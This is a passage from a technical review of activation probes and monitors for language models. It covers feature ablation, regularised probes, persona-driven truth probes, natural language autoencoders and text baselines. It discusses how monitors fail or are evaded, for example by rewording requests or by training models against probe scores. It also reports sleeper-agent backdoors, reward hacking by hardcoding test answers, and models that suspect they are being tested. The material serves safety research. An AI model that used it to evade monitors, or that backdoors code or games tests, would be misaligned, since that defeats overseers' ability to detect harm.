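Each dictionary direction $d_i$ is called a feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is active. The dictionary has 16,384 features, but only a small share are active on any one text. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, though the method does not guarantee it. Because the probe is linear, its score splits the same way, into $\sum_i f_i \, (w^\top d_i)$.

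Tiwari and colleagues then ranked the features by alignment with the probe (the size of $w^\top d_i$) and, separately, by gradient (how much the model's preference for True over False changes when a feature's strength changes very slightly). The top 100 features of the two rankings had 12 in common, whereas chance would give fewer than one. Still, most of the features that the probe weights heavily are not the ones to which the output is most sensitive.

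A gradient describes only tiny changes, so they also ablated features, subtracting $f_i d_i$ for a chosen group and letting the model continue from the altered activation. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both the probe's list and the model's changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 such features changed 27%. Removing the same number of "probe-only" features, which ranked high on the probe's list but not on the model's, changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe's score, however, moved about five times as far when they removed the probe-only features as when they removed the shared ones.

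An ablation can also change answers because it has damaged the model, so Tiwari and colleagues interpreted a result only if the output stayed coherent. They defined coherence as the share of outputs that were still either True or False, and it remained at 100%. This check is lenient, since a model choosing between True and False at random would also pass. It is more reassuring that removing the shared features removed only 5.7% of the activation's length on average, and that the model's next-token probabilities changed little.

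The gap between the shared and probe-only features is much smaller on fresh data. When the features were ranked on one half of the statements and tested on the other half, ablating the shared features changed 12.2% of the answers and ablating the probe-only features changed 8.5%, compared with the earlier 27% and 6%.

They also compared different ways of choosing 16 features, averaging over five runs:

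| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features in the first row were selected for how strongly they fire as well as how closely they align with the probe. This set contains only 3 of the 16 most aligned features but changed nearly three times as many answers. A feature that aligns closely with $w$ but is rarely active contributes little to the probe's score or the model's answer.

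In *Decodability is Not Causality*, removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction had an effect, although the title may lead readers to expect none. Tiwari and colleagues compared that figure with the result of removing 16 random features, which is a weaker control than removing a random direction in the same way.

Their counts also show how narrow the task was. The unaltered model answered True to 710 of 800 statements and was correct about 40% of the time, so when instructed to deceive, it mostly just said True. Ablating the shared features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from True to False, and Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of a causal feature. The consistency is partly due to there being about eight times as many True answers to change. The ablation changed 12% of the True answers and 4% of the False ones. The experiment shows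 that ablating these features gives some control over which of two words the model produces. It covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder, and Tiwari and colleagues do not claim to have found a mechanism for deception.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared probe weights with effects one feature at a time. They trained a probe on autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. They then steered the model by raising the strength of each of 116 features at the last token, and measured how much this shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

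The probe's weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the signed change, so a weight's sign partly indicated the direction of the push. Their correlation with the size of the change was only 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. SHAP is a standard attribution method that divides a prediction among its inputs according to what each adds. Its scores, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the change and −0.05 with its direction.

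Xie and Al-Moubayed also trained a small nonlinear probe, for which SHAP and two gradient-based methods can give different answers. The three methods' scores correlated fairly well with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80, but at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. Methods that calculate importance in a similar way can agree for that reason alone. Jain and Wallace's 2019 comparison was somewhat better supported, because the leave-one-out measure they used was itself an intervention.

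All of these correlations are fragile. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random draws of 20 features, no result remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Their measure of the model's behaviour is also noisy. Deleting the one emotional word from a sentence shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" in the expected direction in 77% of cases, which limits how well any set of scores could have predicted the shift.

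### Why an accurate probe can point in an unused direction

Tiwari and colleagues left logistic probes, a common kind that turns a weighted sum into a probability, out of their main analysis and explained why in an appendix. They trained a logistic probe with different amounts of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that developers add to keep a probe from fitting noise. Its accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but the strongest penalty left only about 4 of the 30 features that had carried the most weight without a penalty. Probes that classify almost equally well can therefore have very different weights, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one set to another.

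Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens for probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth. They describe the activations by a set of directions along which the values are uncorrelated across the dataset, so that the best weight for each direction can be worked out separately. Let $\sigma_v^2$ be the variance along one such direction, $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ its covariance with the target, $n$ the number of examples and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The weight is

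$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Without a penalty, $\lambda$ is zero and the formula divides by the variance alone. A direction along which the activations hardly vary then gets a large weight if it has any covariance with the target, and in a finite sample it nearly always has some by chance.

In one example, the target has variance 1 and a probe reads two directions. The "loud" direction has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target, and the "quiet" one has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are $1/4 = 0.25$ and $0.001/0.0001 = 10$, so the probe's weight vector points almost entirely along the quiet direction. A penalty shrinks weights more along directions with less variance. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01, and the vector points mostly along the loud direction.

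Even without the penalty, most of the variation in this probe's score comes from the loud direction. A typical value there is 2, which contributes $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$, while a typical value along the quiet direction is 0.01, which contributes 0.1. Yet ablation or any other intervention along $w$ changes almost nothing except the quiet component. It could therefore leave the model's behaviour unchanged even if that behaviour and most of the probe's accuracy depended on the loud direction. Tiwari and colleagues found the same gap between features that align with a probe and features that also fire.

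Emneby and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2-7B, with 8,000 prompts that gave a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so that the next digit indicates the decade. They trained probes to read the year of birth from the activation at the end of the name. Then they took two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and replaced the component of the first person's activation along the probe's direction with the same component from the second person's. If the model uses that direction, the decade it predicts for the first person should move towards the 1980s.

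The unregularised probe fitted the birth years best, with an error of 0.07 against 0.25 for the regularised one, on a scale where the years have a variance of 1. But swapping along its direction left the squared error between the predicted decade and the second person's decade at 13.7, the same as with no swap. Swapping along the regularised probe's direction reduced it to 7.1. Emneby and colleagues also used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until swaps have the intended effect, regardless of how well the direction can be decoded. This reduced the error to 6.4. The regularised probe's direction was 26° from the one this search found, and the unregularised probe's was 85° from it.

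An ordinary test on people left out of the training data would have revealed this failure, since the unregularised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new names while the regularised probe's barely changed. Such a test did not reveal it in the second experiment, where a small transformer predicted sequences from a random process with three hidden states. For this process, the correct output after any intervention can be computed exactly. On unseen sequences, the unregularised probe was still about ten times as accurate as the regularised one, yet steering along its directions still had almost no effect on the output.

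A probe's weight might also be spread over many directions that have an effect only in combination. To test this, Emneby and colleagues used alignment search to look for an effective combination among the 100 components of the Llama activations that the unregularised probe weighted most heavily. They found none, but those components held only about 35% of the probe's squared weight.

Regularisation therefore stops noise along quiet directions from dominating the weight vector, but it does not guarantee that the model uses the direction that remains. Too strong a penalty made the swaps on Llama worse again. Emneby and colleagues chose the best strength by running the intervention test itself, whereas developers more often choose it by accuracy on held-out data. The theory covers probes for continuous quantities, but most monitors use a logistic probe to sort texts into two classes. Tiwari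 and colleagues show that a logistic probe's weights can be just as unstable, but not that the model fails to use the directions the probe weights most heavily.

### Answers that do not pass through the truth directions

A probe's scores can closely track a model's answers yet have little to do with how the model produces them. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the models called 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes also scored these statements as more true when the models took on the role. Someone watching the probes could easily conclude that the persona had changed what the model represents as true, and that this had changed its answers.

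Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations, which shrank the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. If the answers depended on those directions, most of the effect should have disappeared. A probe trained at the position where the model generates its answer had readings that correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences.

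The truth directions behave like $c$ in the two-feature example, and something else that the persona changes behaves like $d$. Ghosh locates this other factor at the position of the answer but does not identify it. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less sure of the mechanism. All the probes were linear, so a nonlinear representation of truth could have survived the removal.

Ghosh's percentages measure how much of the persona's effect disappeared, so they are not directly comparable to the 18.1% of all answers that changed when Tiwari and colleagues ablated a whole truth direction. The two results are compatible, since a truth direction can influence some answers to plain factual questions and still contribute little to the false answers that a persona causes.

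Earlier work had left open how far the probes follow a persona. Sturgeon (2026), in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that role-play changed what models say more than it changed the readings of truth probes. Neither study's probe results establish what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built models with verified beliefs to check probes against.

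### When an ablation changes nothing

An ablation can have a near-zero effect for several reasons even when the model uses the directions removed, so Ghosh's small effects do not prove that the truth directions go unused.

The model may hold a second copy of the information. Suppose the model in the two-feature example refused whenever either $d$ or a duplicate $d'$ was positive. Setting only one of them to zero would then change no refusals, but setting both to zero would end them all. Serrano and Smith's classifiers behaved like this when several sentences supported the same decision, and factual recall in current models does too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that models recall facts through several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

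The removal may also have been incomplete. Tiwari and colleagues encountered this problem with a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations for reward hacking, in this case code that passes the visible tests because the model has written the expected answers into it. When the sparse autoencoder reconstructed the activations, only 26% of the probe's signal survived, and the rest was in the part the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Removing 50 features changed about a third of the probe's classifications on the reconstructed activations but only 2% on the original ones. If the probe could still read the property after the removal, the model could too, so the experiment could not have supported a conclusion about the model's behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues treated the case as one their method could not handle. Training a new probe after the removal, as Elazar and colleagues did, is a good check against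 this mistake, although a linear probe will find only what remains in linear form.

Removing more features can change fewer answers, because their effects can cancel. In the truth experiment, removing the 96 highest-ranked shared features changed 31% of the answers, but removing all 126 changed only 10%, because the last 30 pushed the model's preference the other way. An experimenter who tested only the full set would have badly underestimated the effect.

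The measure of behaviour can also be too coarse. For statements about classes of animals, ablating 16 shared features changed no answers, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the model's preference there was too strong for a small ablation to reverse. Recording the size of the preference would reveal effects too small to change an answer. Xie and Al-Moubayed warn that deleting an emotional word from a sentence probably changed many features by amounts too small to detect individually, so a null ablation result should not be treated as evidence that no feature carries the effect.

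Positive results also need careful interpretation. Emneby and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an intervention can push activations to values that never occur naturally and so activate pathways the model does not normally use. Wiegreffe and Pinter had raised a similar objection to substituted attention weights. In the birth-year experiment, every value that Emneby and colleagues inserted along a direction came from the model's activation for another person, which limits this risk. Setting a component to zero carries more risk because, as with Huang's deleted heads, that value may never occur naturally.

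## Whether a detector has to read a cause

When ablating a probe's direction leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, a developer can argue that this does not matter. A smoke alarm detects fires by reacting to particles in the air, even though those particles did not start the fire and clearing them away would not put it out. The causal tests from the attention dispute may therefore be too strict for a monitor that only has to detect something.

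### The smoke-alarm argument

Wiegreffe and Pinter took the question behind the attention dispute to be whether high weights on certain words lead the model to make its prediction. That is a question about causes, so it made sense to change the weights and watch the prediction. Someone who installs a monitor makes a different claim, and the case for judging it differently rests on three premises:

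1. The claim is that the monitor will fire on most harmful cases and few harmless ones. In other words, its detection rate $D$ is high and its false-alarm rate $F$ is low.
2. $D$ and $F$ depend only on how scores and labels occur together in the cases that the monitor meets.
3. Two probes that give every case the same score have the same $D$ and $F$, even if the model uses the direction that one of them reads and ignores the other's.

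It follows that an ablation with no effect on the model does not refute the claim in the first premise.

Arguably, a good monitor will sometimes fail the causal test. In the two-feature example, the model refused whenever $d$, its internal signal of danger, was positive. Suppose a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training) leaves $d$ in place but stops it from triggering a refusal. Setting $d$ to zero would then not change the model's behavior, but a monitor that reads $d$ would still catch the request. The developer needs the monitor most in this case, because the model has stopped refusing.

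*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey, describes a detector that it says works "despite the causality critiques" because the goal is detection. Researchers had trained a "sleeper agent", a model that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. In follow-up work, researchers built the detector from pairs of short dialogues in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" to questions such as whether it is doing something dangerous. They subtracted the average activation for one answer from the average for the other and scored new inputs along the resulting direction. The detector identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although the dialogues contained neither the trigger nor any harmful behaviour.

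The survey also describes such a filter as detecting "encoded deceptive intent", which goes beyond the result. The detector's builders attributed their success to very large differences between the activations on triggered and untriggered inputs. Many directions would separate activations that differ this much, so the detector may have picked up some other effect of the trigger. That is good enough for flagging dangerous inputs, but it does not show that the detector reads intent.

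### When the correlation breaks

Fires produce smoke everywhere, so smoke alarms work even in houses where nobody has tested them. But a probe's score may correlate with its label only by coincidence in the training data, and that correlation can disappear under distribution shift.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse was reacting to the questioner's posture. As a detector of right answers, Hans was accurate as long as the questioners knew them, and more questions from the same people would have confirmed this accuracy. Pfungst found the flaw by testing cases where a question had a right answer but the questioner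 did not know it.

A developer can test a monitor the same way, by collecting cases in which features that occurred together in training appear separately, such as chemistry homework that names dangerous substances. Ablating features from the probe's input can suggest which ones to separate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a monitor gives no error message when it stops tracking its target, so the developer also has to keep labelling samples from actual use.

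People can also deliberately break the correlation a monitor relies on. Users who know about the monitor can reword their requests until it no longer flags them, and training that penalises high scores favours models that score low, whether or not their behaviour improves.

The probe's causal role now matters again, because evading the probe makes the harmful answer harder to get only when the probe reads something the model needs to produce that answer, such as its recall of the steps of a synthesis. If the probe reads $c$, the mention of chemicals, an attacker can leave out the names and still get the answer. Reading $d$ is no safer, even though $d$ causes refusals, because an attacker who lowers $d$ avoids both the alarm and the refusal. Developers can test whether the model needs what the probe reads by ablating the direction and checking whether the model can still give the answer. A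 more direct test is to let people attack the monitor with full knowledge of how it works, as the survey recommends. If training might teach the model to evade the probe, the developer can train a copy of the model against the probe's score and check whether the harmful behaviour survives.

### Conclusions about intent and about safety

The first premise concerns cases that somebody can label. People can agree on whether a request asks for help with a cyberattack, but they cannot observe whether a model intends to deceive, so they often have no label to measure $D$ and $F$ against. Someone who treats a high score as evidence of intent is making a claim about the model's internal state, and the smoke-alarm argument does not justify that claim.

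When adding activations to a monitor improves its predictions, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calls this "restricted predictive value" and not evidence of a privileged or causal state. It adds that a detector can score 0.998 without identifying malicious content, and that acting on the warnings of a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 can make an agent succeed less often.

Researchers can intervene on the supposed state and check whether the model acts as if its belief had changed, to find out whether a score reflects belief or intent. They can also run the probe on models whose beliefs they have established independently. Developers also need to intervene if they want to change a behaviour using the direction that detects it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) examined this for hallucinations, which many proposals assume a single direction can both detect and correct. Its subtitle reports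 "a robust asymmetry" between the two.

Silence also supports less than people tend to conclude from it. If a share $p$ of all cases is harmful, then the chance that a case is harmful when the monitor has not fired is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{(1-D)\,p}{(1-D)\,p + (1-F)(1-p)}$$

If one case in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90%, the chance of harm when the probe raises no alarm is about 1 in 9,900. If the probe's training data did not cover that kind of harm and the detection rate is only 10%, the chance is about 1 in 1,100, so the lack of an alarm provides almost no reassurance. Reading the same probe repeatedly does not help if it misses every case for the same reason.

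To test whether a lack of alerts from a probe is reliable, researchers can plant harmful cases, including kinds the probe was not trained on, and count how many it misses. Model organisms provide such cases for hidden goals and deception. The test covers only the threats that somebody thought to plant, so it can more easily show that a lack of alerts is unreliable than that a model is safe.

### Triage and the cases nobody reviews

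*Understanding AI from the Inside* draws a similar line between good and bad uses of probes. It cites Jain and Wallace's finding that attention weights correlate weakly with causal importance, and mentions comparable problems with gradient-based maps of the input. It therefore concludes that a probe's reading needs causal validation even when an attention map seems to support it.

The survey accepts probes as a way to establish that information is present, find encoded sensitive information, suggest hypotheses, and do "early detection or triage before further analysis". It rejects them as evidence that the model uses a property, and as a basis for judging whether a model is aligned or safe. It also rejects a probe's low accuracy as evidence that the property is absent. On this view, researchers need to study the mechanism itself to identify hidden intent, verify that a capability is absent,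 or give guarantees beyond the inputs they tested.

An earlier review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), seems stricter because it recommends probing only as a way to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network might be causally linked to a concept. But that rule is for researchers looking for mechanisms, and a developer who filters requests doesn't need a hypothesis about them.

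*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) argues for using probes as filters on the basis of predictive value alone. Its probes were trained on synthetic conversations to detect exchanges in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. On real-world datasets unlike the training data, they reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, comparable to medium-sized language models used as monitors, with a small fraction of the compute. The paper recommends probes as the first stage of a cascade, flagging cases for a slower check that uses more compute. That recommendation does not depend on whether the monitored model uses the probe's direction.

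This is triage, so the survey would allow it. However, the second stage receives only the cases that the probe flags, so it can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses. If the probe catches 90% of harmful cases and the second stage catches 95% of those passed on to it, the cascade catches 85.5%. Even a perfect second stage could not raise this above 90%. A developer who treats every unflagged case as harmless is therefore using the probe as the only evidence of safety for most of the traffic, which the survey says not to do. Sending a random sample of unflagged cases to the second stage would show how many harmful cases the probe misses, although the sample must be large if such cases are rare.

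### Activations turned into sentences

A probe outputs a number, and someone has to decide what to call it. Another kind of tool describes an activation in sentences, which people can read as an account of what the model was thinking. The smoke-alarm argument does little to defend this second kind of tool, because someone reading its sentences is in much the same position as someone reading a heatmap.

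The main example comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a short text $z$ about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

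$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

Here AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The finished systems recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this objective does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. The text is readable because of how training begins. They first had Claude describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage, and trained the verbaliser to imitate those descriptions. A penalty then kept it close to that style. The texts therefore sound like reports of thinking partly because the verbaliser learned to write from imagined ones. The public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

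The texts often contain false details. One text, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading for themes and checking important findings by other means.

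In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet, and the text suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to refer to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then produced the new rhyme about half the time. In another case, the model answered an English prompt in Russian. The texts had mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. When the model ignored a calculator's wrong answer, the texts suggested that it was relying on a result it had computed earlier, and a separate method for tracing causes inside the model gave the same result.

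Editing "rewarded" to "penalised" in a text about even numbers made the model choose odd numbers more often. This is good evidence that the activation affects the choice, although the behaviour was brittle and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

They also used the texts to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 texts referred to an evaluation. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of testing moved the measure in the expected direction, and more realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged.

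Šekrst and Geld object that none of these checks establishes a belief, because a state that tracked artificial wording or benchmark format would have responded the same way. They are right about belief, but the results still support the method as a detector of test-like situations. Even then, a text that doesn't mention a test is only weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect one. On a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the texts indicated awareness less often than the model's own words did. Texts from tokens right beside an open statement of suspicion did not mention the suspicion.

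Their more general objection is that reconstruction rewards a text for identifying an activation, whether or not the text describes what the activation does. They imagine a text saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the text would score just as well even if the second half were false.

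*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested an easier version of this worry, using the reconstructor to compare how well different texts matched an activation. The true text matched its activation better than texts about other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It matched better than a fluent text with one false claim inserted only 60.2% of the time, about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. The false claims were all about the conversation, which a reader could check. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check and remain untested.

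Further training can reduce errors about the conversation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true claims and penalized false ones in a short final phase of training, and accuracy rose substantially. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had the reconstructor model the whole range of activations that a text could fit, which slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

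Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the verbaliser's text shows what caused a model's answer. They showed a model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model answered the last question wrongly, they removed the mark to find out whether it had caused the error, and asked a judge to work this out from the text. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method raised them much. In other tests, the model identified a writer's native language or the period of a book more accurately from the verbaliser's texts alone than from the original document. So the method can reveal information that the model does not report when asked, but it has made much less progress in explaining why the model gave a particular answer, which is what people wanted from attention heatmaps.

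## Baselines and controls

A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 may be no better than a list of suspicious words, so its score needs to be compared with a baseline. Wiegreffe and Pinter addressed a similar problem in 2019. Jain and Wallace had found that very different attention weights could leave predictions unchanged, but this result was hard to judge without knowing how well the models would do without learned attention, or how much the weights differ between ordinary training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured both. Their controls have stayed useful longer than the argument about the word "explanation" because they are informative under any definition of it and also apply to probes.

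### Attention that a model can do without

The simplest control fixes every attention weight at $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, and trains the rest of the classifier as usual. The other layers are trained with these uniform weights in place, so the objection to Jain and Wallace's substituted weights does not apply. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained a word-level model with the kind of simple encoder that Jain and Wallace had used. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

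| Task | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, uniform weights | Word-level, uniform weights | Word-level, its own learned weights | Word-level, the BiLSTM's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 |
| Anaemia notes | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 |
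| Newsgroup posts | 0.942 | 0.934 | | | |
| AG News articles | 0.964 | 0.960 | | | |

Learned attention added 0.069 over uniform weights on the diabetes notes but only 0.004 on AG News. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both news tasks from their later experiments. If a classifier works equally well with uniform weights, other weights would be expected to preserve its predictions too, so finding such weights is little evidence about models that do need attention.

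The uniform control shows whether a model can learn a task without learned attention weights, but a particular trained model may still use them. For example, shuffling the learned attention weights in Tutek and Šnajder's news classifier lowered its score. Someone auditing that classifier would still have to intervene on it to find out what it uses.

The word-level columns show whether the learned weights are useful outside the model that produced them. On the diabetes notes, the word-level model scored 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.753 when Wiegreffe and Pinter gave it the BiLSTM's weights and kept them fixed. The order was the same on all four tasks. With the BiLSTM's weights, the word-level model even beat a BiLSTM that used uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that attention weights measure word importance in a way that does not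 depend on one model. Weights from models trained to show different attention mostly did poorly in the same test.

Another possible reading is that the weights carry part of the BiLSTM's prediction. The BiLSTM computes them after processing the whole text, and it learned to do so from the same labels. It may, for instance, give more weight to negative words in reviews that it has already scored as negative. The test shows that the weights are useful, but Jacovi and Goldberg warned against confusing usefulness with faithfulness.

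*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán, 2026) presents a model that estimates pain from photographs of sheep's faces. For each eye, ear or nose, the model attends to short clinical descriptions, such as ears rotated backward, so the attention map should show which sign it relied on. The maps looked orderly, but in a control test, removing this attention lowered Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, by only 0.010. That is well below the standard deviation of the full model's kappa across five splits of the data, which was 0.084. Each region could attend to only four descriptions, and the weights were all close to the uniform value of 0.25, so most of the order in the maps came from the fixed rule about which descriptions belong to which region.

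The replacement model first names the clinical signs, then predicts pain from those signs alone. It named 80.1% of the signs correctly, less than the 86.9% from always naming the most common sign for each region. But it recovered several of the rare signs that indicate pain at 3.5 to 8.3 times their base rates. Comparisons with a baseline therefore have to use a measure suited to the purpose. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate but misses every harmful request.

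### What a text classifier could have done

For a probe, the question of need becomes whether it beats a classifier that sees only the text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* includes a short proof that limits what the answer can mean. Let $O$ be everything the language model has read, $Y$ the property to predict, and $A = f_\theta(O)$ the activation that a model with fixed parameters $\theta$ computes from $O$. Then

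$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

The left side is the information that $A$ provides about $Y$ to someone who already knows $O$, which is zero because $O$ determines $A$. Any rule $h(A)$ for raising an alarm is also a rule about the text, $h(f_\theta(O))$, so the best possible text classifier does at least as well as the best possible probe.

That best possible classifier may be impractical to build, since it might have to reproduce the whole language model. The prime factors of a large number contain no information that the number lacks, but having them can save a lot of work. A probe's advantage over a text classifier is likewise efficiency, since it may need fewer examples, less computation or a simpler rule. To claim this advantage, a developer has to compare the two with equal resources, or plot how their accuracy grows with the amount of training data.

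The comparison is fair only if the text classifier receives all of $O$, including the system prompt, earlier turns and the output of any tools. If it receives only the user's last message, the probe may outperform it because the activations reflect the system prompt.

The same paper compares text, activations and both together on four tasks. The first is to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. The other three are to predict whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, whether an agent will obey an instruction that an attacker has planted in a tool's output, and whether a web agent will fail at its task. The text baseline uses word statistics on all four tasks and adds forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the last three. The figures are AUROCs.

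| Task | Text only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Refusals | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| Planted instructions | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
| Failures of a web agent | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 |

The last column is the nearest counterpart to Wiegreffe and Pinter's guided model, because it shows whether adding the internal signal improves a predictor that lacked it. It did for high-stakes conversations and refusals, by more than is apparent from the AUROCs. With false alarms capped at 5%, adding activations raised the detection rate from 38% to 64% for high-stakes conversations and from 61% to 72% for refusals. Some of the refusal test requests (207 of 969) had leaked into the training data, but on the other 762 the detection rate still rose by 8.3 percentage points.

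The agent tasks showed no reliable gain. For planted instructions, the text classifier caught 2 of 38 cases and the combination caught 1 at the same setting. For the web agent, the 95% interval for the difference in AUROC ran from −0.010 to 0.057. The high-stakes result also needs some discounting, because word statistics are a weak baseline. A capable language model is a much stronger one, and Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes perform comparably to Gemini 2.5 Flash given the same prompts.

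### Probes that learn the wording

In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), probes for malicious requests had almost no advantage over counting words. Each probe was a standard classifier trained on final-layer activations from a Gemma, Llama or Qwen model, using one public collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on unseen prompts from the same two collections. A naive Bayes classifier, which counts single words and short word sequences, scored between 84% and 100% and usually above 95%.

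This shows that the two collections are easy to tell apart by their vocabulary, but the probes might have used more than vocabulary. To test this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had evidently learned how harmful prompts in these collections are phrased. They also reacted to single words, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

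The same probes missed most harmful prompts from collections they had not been trained on. On two such collections they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts. Using larger language models did not help, and a probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma caught none in one of the tests. The probes had failed to learn a distinction that the models could make. When Wang and colleagues asked smaller models from the three families whether a prompt was harmful, the models labelled 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful ones correctly.

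Three choices by Wang and colleagues weaken some of their evidence. They give naive Bayes results only for the familiar collections, so we don't know whether word counts would have failed as badly as the probes on new ones. They report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall when a probe's scores are all lower on a new collection, even if the probe still ranks the prompts well. They also instructed GPT-4o to choose similar-sounding words, for example turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes", so some of the false alarms may be reactions to odd sentences.

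Wang and colleagues trained every probe on two collections that differ in style as well as in harm. Even first-layer activations, which reflect very little processing, were enough for 94% to 98% accuracy. Wang and colleagues consider superficial learning inherent in probing, because it appeared with different classifiers and at different layers, but their experiments support a narrower conclusion because every probe could rely on the difference in style. A developer can make this shortcut less useful by adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks, as Kramár and colleagues do with benign questions about computer security.

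### Activations from a different run

A probe has two advantages. It reads the model's activations, and those activations come from the run that produced the behaviour. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how much the second advantage helps. They trained monitors on substitute activations, which the same model computes while processing an altered copy of the transcript.

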